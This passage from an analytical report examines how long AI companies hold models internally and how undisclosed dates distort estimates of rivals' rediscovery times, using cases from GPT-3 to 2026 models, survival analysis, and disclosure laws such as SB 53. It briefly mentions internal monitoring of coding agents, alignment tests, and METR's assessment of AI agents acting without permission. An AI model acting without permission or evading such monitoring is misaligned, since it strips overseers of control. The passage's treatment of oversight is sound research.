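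Staff may also be unable to fully use a model their company is withholding. From 7 August, OpenAI stopped internal work with Astra that didn't meet its new security rules, and on 18 August a significant number of tasks were still waiting. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that new Astra models had to pass alignment tests and then a period of restricted use before most staff could use them as coding agents. Monitoring also took roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI said its security changes had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

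The 33 days that OpenAI is known to have held Astra therefore helped its researchers less than 33 days of unrestricted use would have. Anthropic's staff, by comparison, had wide access to Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it.

The value of a lead also depends on why the company is withholding the model. A company that withholds a finished, safe model to help its own researchers has a usable lead for the whole period. If the model is unfinished, counting from its first impressive result exaggerates the lead over a rival's finished product. If it is unsafe, the company has the capability but may be unable to use it without risking another incident like the one at Hugging Face. Outsiders usually have only the company's word for which reason applies, and citing safety sounds better than admitting the model is unfinished. Both reasons probably applied to Astra, since OpenAI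 was still training the model while it strengthened the safeguards.

### Whether holding times are shrinking

In the Redwood Research essay on insider information, Buck argues that competition now forces AI companies to release most models soon after they finish training and testing them. He writes that this pressure will probably keep OpenAI from holding back a leading model for seven months again, as it did with GPT-4. He wrote this after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and before it released Fable 5, so the later cases are a test of his view.

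| Model | Start of the count | Holding time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of training | 195 to 225 days |
| o1-preview | First reports of Q* | At least 295 days |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Training, by Amodei's dates | 2 to 5 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | First wide internal use, counted to the release of Fable 5 | 105 days |
| GPT-5.5 | First dated outside test | At least 21 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | Publication of its first results | At least 33 days |
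| OpenAI's mathematics model | Navier–Stokes solution | At least 85 days, still unreleased on 29 November |

The table doesn't establish a trend, because the counts start from different events and four of the seven figures are minimums. GPT-5.5 and Astra seem to support Buck, but their figures are low partly because the first dated evidence of each model came late. The figure for the mathematics model can only grow. OpenAI would have to hold it until at least mid-March 2027 to match the shortest estimate for GPT-4. (The treatment of models that are still unreleased belongs with the statistics of missing dates.)

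*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* notes that Anthropic's staff used several versions of Claude Opus 4.6 during the late stages of its training. A lead measured from first internal use to public release can therefore grow even if the time between the end of training and release does not.

Buck also estimates how much employees know that outsiders don't. He imagines choosing between a job at a leading AI company and a crystal ball that reveals everything he would otherwise learn about AI some months later. He guesses that the two would be equally useful to him if the crystal ball showed 2.5 months ahead, and company staff he asked informally gave similar answers.

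The 2.5-month estimate covers all knowledge useful for making AI safer, so it doesn't measure holding time. Buck thinks the most important part is what employees know about safety techniques and how their company behaves, and that they learn little about new models' abilities much earlier than outsiders do. The estimate also doesn't measure a company's lead over a rival, because employees know mainly about their own company.

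The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 were less confident that competition would lead to quick releases. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer about models that could meaningfully speed up AI research, ten expected companies to keep such models internal and four expected public release. The other six gave answers in between, for example that it would depend on the company. One interviewee estimated that $100,000 of computing power could do research worth $1 million in salaries, so using it to serve customers would be wasteful. A start-up founder disagreed, saying that "holding a model back is expensive" for companies that need to raise billions from investors every year.

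Astra supports the founder's side, since OpenAI used it internally as a coding agent and still released it. The mathematics model supports the other side, but less strongly, because OpenAI hasn't said whether the model speeds up AI research. Buck himself expects the pressure to release to weaken if one company pulls clearly ahead, for example because its models speed up its own research.

Both sides could be right. Another interviewee expected companies to keep their largest models private and use them to train cheaper ones for sale. A company that did this could release each cheaper model within weeks of finishing it, so its holding times would look short even as its best internal model moved further ahead of anything the public could use.

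## How undisclosed dates distort estimates of rediscovery time

Rediscovery time is how long a rival takes to discover a technique independently, counted from the leader's internal discovery date. The table compares one leader and one follower from each of the seven cases. A negative lag means the follower came first.

| Leader's model | Internal event and date | Disclosure | Release | Rival's match | Release lag | Possible internal lag | Quality of the internal dates |
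|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | End of training, about December 2019 | May 2020 | May 2020 (paper) | Gopher, trained by December 2020, published December 2021 | 19 months | 7 to 12 months | Good for Gopher, an outsider's recollection for GPT-3 |
| GPT-4 | End of training, August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | 14 March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus, 4 March 2024 | 12 months | 12 to 16 months, if Anthropic held Claude for 3 to 6 | Good to the month for GPT-4, assumed for Claude |
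| o1-preview | First demonstration, around October 2023 | 12 September 2024 (leak on 22 November 2023) | 12 September 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview, 20 November 2024 | 69 days | About 2 to 14 months | A recollection for OpenAI, nothing for DeepSeek |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Training, January to April 2024 | 20 June 2024 | 20 June 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, trained November to December 2024, released 26 December | 6 months | 6 to 11 months | Both from Anthropic's chief executive |
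| Gemini Deep Think | Gold-medal level, July 2024 to July 2025 | 21 July 2025 | 1 August 2025 (weaker version) | OpenAI's model, May to July 2025; possible successor released 11 December | 132 days | −2 to 12 months | Exact for the shared test, poor for anything earlier |
| Claude Mythos Preview | First wide internal use, 24 February 2026 | 26 March 2026 | 9 June 2026 (as Fable 5) | GPT-5.5, with outside testers by 2 April 2026, released 23 April | −47 days | At most 37 days | Exact for Anthropic, only a latest date for OpenAI |
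| OpenAI's mathematics model | Navier–Stokes solution, 5 September 2026 | 8 September 2026 | None by 29 November 2026 | None known | None | At least 85 days, if no rival has matched it privately | Exact, but the model existed earlier |

All seven leaders had a model or an early result before the public could use it, usually months before. The release lag is wrong in different directions in different cases. For GPT-4, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it is at the bottom of the range of possible leads, so it probably understates the lead. For GPT-3, it is well above the top of the range because DeepMind kept Gopher unpublished for a year. For Mythos, it probably has the wrong sign.

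Most of the uncertainty comes from the followers. Among them, only DeepMind published good training dates for its own model. For the others, the range depends on an assumption, a competitor's estimate or the day outside testers got access.

### Why release dates shorten long leads

A leader chooses its release date partly by how close its rivals seem, because waiting when one is close could mean coming second. If no rival seems close, the leader can test the model for longer or keep it for its own research. Leaders with long leads therefore tend to have long holding times, and by the lag identity, each extra month of holding shortens the release lag by a month.

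In the invented example below, each leader waits for half the length of its internal lead before releasing its model, and every follower waits two months before releasing its own.

| Internal lead | Leader's holding time | Follower's holding time | Release lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 months | 2 months | 4 months |
| 12 months | 6 months | 2 months | 8 months |
| 24 months | 12 months | 2 months | 14 months |

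The release lag equals the shortest lead but understates the longest by ten months. As a result, the longest lead looks three and a half times as long as the shortest, when it is actually six times as long.

The real cases fit this pattern loosely. OpenAI held GPT-4 and its early reasoning work longer than any other leader in the table is known to have held a model, and its leads in those two cases may also have been the longest. But Anthropic waited 105 days to release a version of Mythos to the public, although OpenAI was at most 37 days behind. Anthropic waited mainly because of security concerns, which can delay a release however close rivals are.

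### Why rivals release together

A leader's release can also prompt rivals to release comparable models they have been holding back, because they now have less to keep secret and may lose customers if they wait.

Suppose a leader finishes a model in month 0 and releases it in month 12. Three rivals finish comparable models in months 4, 8 and 11, and each plans to wait a year before releasing. After the leader's release, they change their plans and release in months 13, 14 and 14. On average, they release less than two months after the leader, but they finished almost eight months after it. An observer who saw only the release dates would probably conclude that all three had copied the leader within weeks, though they had all finished before the leader's release.

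The release of o1-preview may have affected the reasoning models that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Google released in the next 130 days. Release dates can't show whether those models were nearly ready beforehand or were a response. Internal dates sometimes can, as with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had reportedly finished pretraining before the news of Mythos leaked.

Rivals don't always react this way, as DeepMind's long wait to publish Gopher shows.

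### Techniques that outsiders never hear about

Nobody outside a company can time the rediscovery of a technique they don't know exists. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a public model leaves evidence whether or not its developer cooperates, because users report problems, researchers study it, and journalists and competitors scrutinize it. Internal use leaves no such evidence. Stix and colleagues think companies will probably use a growing number of their most advanced systems only internally, possibly for as long as those systems are in service. If so, the public record will become less complete.

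Leaving out techniques that were never disclosed could make the average rediscovery time look too short or too long. Suppose leaders discover ten techniques and the public eventually hears about six. Rivals took six months to rediscover four of those and 18 months to rediscover the other two, an average of ten months. If rivals also needed 18 months for each of the four secret techniques, the true average for all ten would be 13.2 months. If they needed only three months for each and also kept quiet, it would be 7.2 months. Nothing about the six known techniques makes either figure more likely.

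A company may hide a technique because it keeps the company far ahead, but several companies may also know the same unpublished technique. This would have been true of compute-optimal scaling if Anthropic and OpenAI knew about it before DeepMind published.

Evidence about holding times is similarly incomplete. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* includes only models for which someone published how long outside testers had access, and it warns that these models may not represent the industry. Companies that say little about testing could have much longer or shorter holding times.

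### Leads that are still running

Averaging only the leads that have ended leaves out those that rivals have not yet closed, which are more likely to be long. Suppose leaders discovered ten techniques exactly a year ago, and rivals need three months to match five of them and 24 months to match the other five. Today, the completed leads average three months, although the true average is 13.5. Counting the unmatched techniques at their current age of 12 months raises the estimate to 7.5 months, which is still too low because those leads will last another year.

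OpenAI's mathematics model is the only case in the table without a known match. Leaving it out would discard a lead because it was still ongoing, and entering it as 85 days would wrongly record that lead as finished.

*How far behind are open models?* has the same weakness, because its estimates leave out scores that only closed models have reached. Epoch AI's daily average avoids part of this problem.

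### Matches that weren't independent

In many cases in the public record, the rival matched the leader's technique after learning of the leader's success. Suppose a rival working alone would need 20 months to find a technique. The leader discloses it after eight months, and with that knowledge the rival matches it four months later. Recording a rediscovery time of 12 months understates the time the rival would have needed alone by eight months. The dates show only that the rival would have needed more than eight months without the disclosure.

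Rivals also stop working unaided once a discovery leaks or once they can study or train on the outputs of a publicly available model. SemiAnalysis describes a cycle in which rivals reverse-engineer whatever a leader has deployed. Matching a leader this way does not count as independent discovery.

Excluding such matches removes most of the evidence in the table. If Gwern's recollection is right, DeepMind had about five months to match GPT-3 before OpenAI published its paper. OpenAI's rivals had at least five months to match GPT-4 before some of their staff could try it through Bing. DeepSeek had three to seven weeks between Brown's approximate date for the first demonstration and the Q* leak, and at least about two months between Anthropic's training of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its release. OpenAI's rivals had three days to match the mathematics model between the Navier–Stokes solution and the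 announcement. No rival is known to have produced a match in any of these periods, so each gives only a minimum rediscovery time.

That leaves the two Olympiad models and GPT-5.5 as possible independent matches. Nobody outside Google and OpenAI knows which company reached gold-medal level first, and OpenAI may have built GPT-5.5 with different techniques from those used for Mythos. The seven cases therefore provide almost no evidence about what a rival could achieve without help, given more than about six months.

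### Estimating from incomplete dates

A censored date can still be useful if the analyst records it as a range. The shortest possible internal lag runs from the leader's latest date to the follower's earliest, and the longest runs from the leader's earliest date to the follower's latest. If the leader first demonstrated a technique between January and March, and the follower between September and November of the same year, the lag is between six and ten months. If no rival has matched the technique, or if rivals learned about it before matching it, the analyst can set a minimum for the rediscovery time but no maximum.

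Survival analysis can combine these ranges and minimums. Medical researchers use it to estimate how long patients live after a treatment when some are still alive at the end of the study. Here, a technique counts as surviving until a rival rediscovers it. The five techniques below are hypothetical.

| Technique | When a rival rediscovered it | Release lag |
|---|---|---|
| A | After 2 to 4 months | 3 months |
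| B | After 5 to 7 months | 4 months |
| C | Not yet, 8 months after discovery | None |
| D | After 10 to 14 months | 8 months |
| E | Not yet, 18 months after discovery | None |

All five techniques start out unmatched. By month 4, a rival has rediscovered A, which leaves four of the five, or 80%, unmatched. By month 7, a rival has rediscovered B, one of the four remaining techniques, so the unmatched share falls by a quarter, to 60%.

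C drops out of the calculation at month 8 because nobody knows what happens to it after that. The share stays at 60%, since no rival has matched C. Only D and E are still under observation when a rival rediscovers D, so the share falls by half, to 30%, somewhere between months 10 and 14. It stays there until the data end at month 18.

C still affects the estimate after being dropped. The method assumes that C, having lasted eight months, has the same prospects as the other techniques that lasted at least that long. It therefore divides C's fifth of the sample equally between D and E, raising the weight of each from 20% to 30%.

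The unmatched share falls below half between months 10 and 14, so the median rediscovery time is in that range. The three release lags average only five months. Holding times explain part of the difference, since the internal lags for the same three techniques average about seven months, using the midpoint of each range. The rest comes from leaving out C and E, which have already gone unmatched for longer than some of the matched techniques did.

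The mean rediscovery time is harder to estimate because E could stay unmatched for years, but the mean does have a minimum. If rivals matched A, B and D as early as their ranges allow and everything else in month 18, the survival estimate would give a mean of 9.8 months, almost twice the average release lag.

The same method can account for disclosure. If the company that discovered B had announced it in month 4, B would count as unmatched after four months of unaided work, whatever rivals did next. The estimated share still unmatched after 14 months would then be 40% instead of 30%.

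The calculation was easy because the ranges for A, B and D don't overlap. When ranges overlap, a computer can start with a guess, divide each technique's weight among the periods its range allows, and repeat this until the estimate stops changing. Wide ranges can change the estimate a lot. If we knew only that a rival had rediscovered B after five to 14 months, the method would put B in months 10 to 14 along with D, because their ranges overlap there. The estimated share still unmatched after seven months would then rise from 60% to 80%.

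The method also assumes that the time at which the unaided period ends is unrelated to how close rivals are to finding the technique. That may be false for AI companies, because a leader that expects a rival to announce the same technique next month has a reason to announce first. If leaders often do this, rivals were closer to finding the disclosed techniques than the method assumes, so it overestimates rediscovery time.

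### Why these cases don't give a general rate

Combining the seven ranges in one calculation would mean little, because the sample includes only cases where somebody published or leaked an internal date. People are more likely to do that for a famous model, or when an early date makes their company look good. Ordinary advances that several companies made at about the same time are much less likely to attract attention.

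The internal dates also refer to different events, so combining them would mix different kinds of lag. Three rows are about matching a model's general ability, which a rival can do without finding any particular technique.

The cases are also not independent of one another. OpenAI is the leader in four of them and the follower in two more, and DeepSeek is the follower in two. A change in OpenAI's release policy could therefore affect most of the table at once. In addition, few companies had the money and the conviction to build a model like GPT-3 in 2020, while many were competing at the frontier in 2026, so an average over both periods might not describe either.

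Even without these problems, seven cases would be too few for a precise estimate. Suppose an analyst had exact dates for seven randomly chosen techniques, and rivals had taken ten months on average to rediscover them. If the chance of rediscovery was the same every month, the 95% confidence interval for the true average would run from about five to 25 months.

### Scoring forecasts of a decisive lead

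Some forecasters expect one AI project to get so far ahead that its rivals can't catch up. Stix and colleagues explain that this could happen if a company used a sufficiently capable model to automate the work of its own AI researchers, who are among its scarcest and most valuable staff. The company furthest ahead would then be best able to increase its lead.

Undisclosed dates weaken the common objection that rivals have always been close behind. One version of this objection is that the follower is never more than six months behind. The release lag is more than six months for GPT-3, GPT-4 and, by six days, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and six months or less for o1-preview, the Olympiad models and Mythos. The internal lag is also more than six months for GPT-3 and GPT-4, and probably for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it is clearly six months or less only for Mythos. For o1-preview and the Olympiad models,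 it could be on either side of six months.

A forecaster should therefore say which dates a prediction refers to, and whoever scores it should leave it unresolved if the range of possible leads includes the prediction's threshold. The o1-preview lead could be anywhere from two to 14 months, so using the low figure would unfairly favour sceptics and using the high one would unfairly count against them.

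The longer OpenAI's hidden early leads were, the harder it is to argue that a year's lead is usually decisive, because OpenAI lost them. It was probably 12 to 16 months ahead of Anthropic with GPT-4, and it may have led by about a year in reasoning models. But by September 2026, the best public models from the two companies were within two points of each other on Epoch AI's index.

Suppose one theory gives a year-long lead a 50% chance of leading to lasting dominance, and another gives it 5%. A forecaster who starts out equally confident in both should have about 34% confidence in the first theory after one such lead fails to produce lasting dominance, and about 22% after two. GPT-4 is a fairly clear example, but o1-preview may not be one, so the 22% figure needs more caution. This is a moderate change, and it depends on both theories being about the same kind of lead.

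GPT-4 was valuable, but OpenAI couldn't use it to do much of its AI research, and the early reasoning models couldn't automate that research either. OpenAI's failure to dominate because of GPT-4 is therefore weak evidence against the forecast that a developer will gain a decisive lead only after AI can greatly speed up AI research.

This reply is reasonable, and it also shows why a lead measured in months could become a poor guide to the gap in ability. A leader might be six months ahead when it builds a model that doubles the speed of its research. If its rival builds an equivalent model six months later and speeds up by the same amount, the rival remains six months behind. But during those six months the leader does as much research as it previously did in a year, so the gap in ability doubles while the release lag and the internal lag stay the same.

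If a forecaster dismisses OpenAI's failure to keep its lead because the earlier cases are too different, they can't then use its long hidden lead as evidence that dominance is likely. The earlier cases are still evidence that companies can keep a large advance quiet for months, but not of what happens when the advance itself speeds up research.

Mythos is closer to the kind of model such forecasts describe, but it is a weak test of whether a lead can be decisive. Anthropic judged that it less than doubled the overall pace of the company's research, and OpenAI was at most 37 days behind. Even a full doubling over 37 days would have given Anthropic only 37 extra days' worth of research at its earlier pace. A longer lead with a model that speeds up research much more would be a better test.

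### Records that would narrow the ranges

The most useful new record would be the date each company first used a model internally, with a clear description of that use. Anthropic's disclosure for Mythos shows that a company can publish this. If companies also published the dates of the end of pretraining and the first successful demonstration, analysts could compare the same milestones across companies.

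Charnock and colleagues, who study internal use, considered asking developers to disclose how long each internal model had been in use, but decided that this mattered less than what the models do, how independently they work and how the company monitors them. That ranking makes sense for their aim of judging safety. They also want developers to describe broadly how the abilities of their internal models differ from those of their public ones. This is one of their four top priorities, and it would help measure leads by giving some idea of what an index of public models leaves out.

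They also recommend a report at least every 90 days, and sooner after a significant change. Unlike documents published with each release, regular reports would cover models that never reach the public. But 90 days is a long interval for measuring leads. If each company's first internal use could have fallen anywhere within a quarter, the estimated lead could be wrong by about three months in either direction.

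To protect commercial secrets, Charnock and colleagues suggest giving sensitive information to auditors and regulators first and publishing some of it after a short delay. A delay would do little harm to research on past leads, because exact dates for GPT-4 or o1 would be just as useful today as they would have been in 2024.

California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law for developers of very large models, creates some of these records but keeps most of them from the public. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, shows that a developer must publish a report, including the release date, before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The report doesn't have to include the date training ended or the date the model was first used internally. The law defines deployment as making a model available to third parties for purposes other than developing or evaluating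 it, so a company that uses a model only internally doesn't have to publish a report on it.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries might mention when a company started using a model, but the law doesn't require it. They are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

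The office's annual reports won't fill the gap. From 2027, the office must report on critical safety incidents, using anonymised and combined information. A developer's incident report must give a date and state whether the incident involved internal use, but readers of the annual report may not be able to tell which company or model was involved. The law doesn't require the office to publish anything from the internal-use summaries.

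Lawmakers removed internal-use risk assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). If a developer removes sensitive information from a document it has to publish, the final law still requires it to keep the complete version for five years.

Even regulators may learn little about dates from the current rules. Kwon and Casper note that SB 53 refers to using a model "extensively" inside a company without defining the word, and provides no independent way to verify developers' reports. It also doesn't specify which changes to an internal model require a new disclosure between regular reports. They found the same gaps in New York's RAISE Act, which requires developers to register but not to identify their internal models. The European Union's code of practice requires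 a detailed report when a company puts a model on the market, but for a model in internal use, the main document is a more general safety framework.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy and notes that it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. If other states copy SB 53's reporting rules without asking for internal discovery dates, they will gather more evidence about safety but little about which developer was ahead.

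Outside testers can supply dates even when the law doesn't require companies to disclose them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models between 16 February and 16 March 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the companies provided private information about how they used the models internally. METR was assessing the risk of AI agents acting without permission, not measuring leads. But giving several companies' internal models the same tests at regular intervals would work much like the series of exams proposed for mathematics, and companies would have less room to enter a weaker model.

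The testing dates would need to be precise. Anthropic opened Mythos to wide internal use on 24 February, eight days into METR's assessment period, so the company's most capable model on 16 February may not have been its most capable a month later. A comparison that gave only the overall period could miss this change.

California may eventually require more outside testing. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents November 2026 recommendations for independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. Testers who examined a model during training would have dated evidence of what it could do, even if the company released it much later or never. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the same proposals would make developers disclose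 how much computing power they use to automate AI development. That disclosure wouldn't show when a model was developed, but it could help show whether a hidden lead was speeding up research.

Lawmakers would still have to turn these recommendations into bills and decide who could see the dates. A regulator could use confidential test records to determine which company was ahead, but forecasters could use the dates only if the regulator or the companies published them, even if they did so years later.
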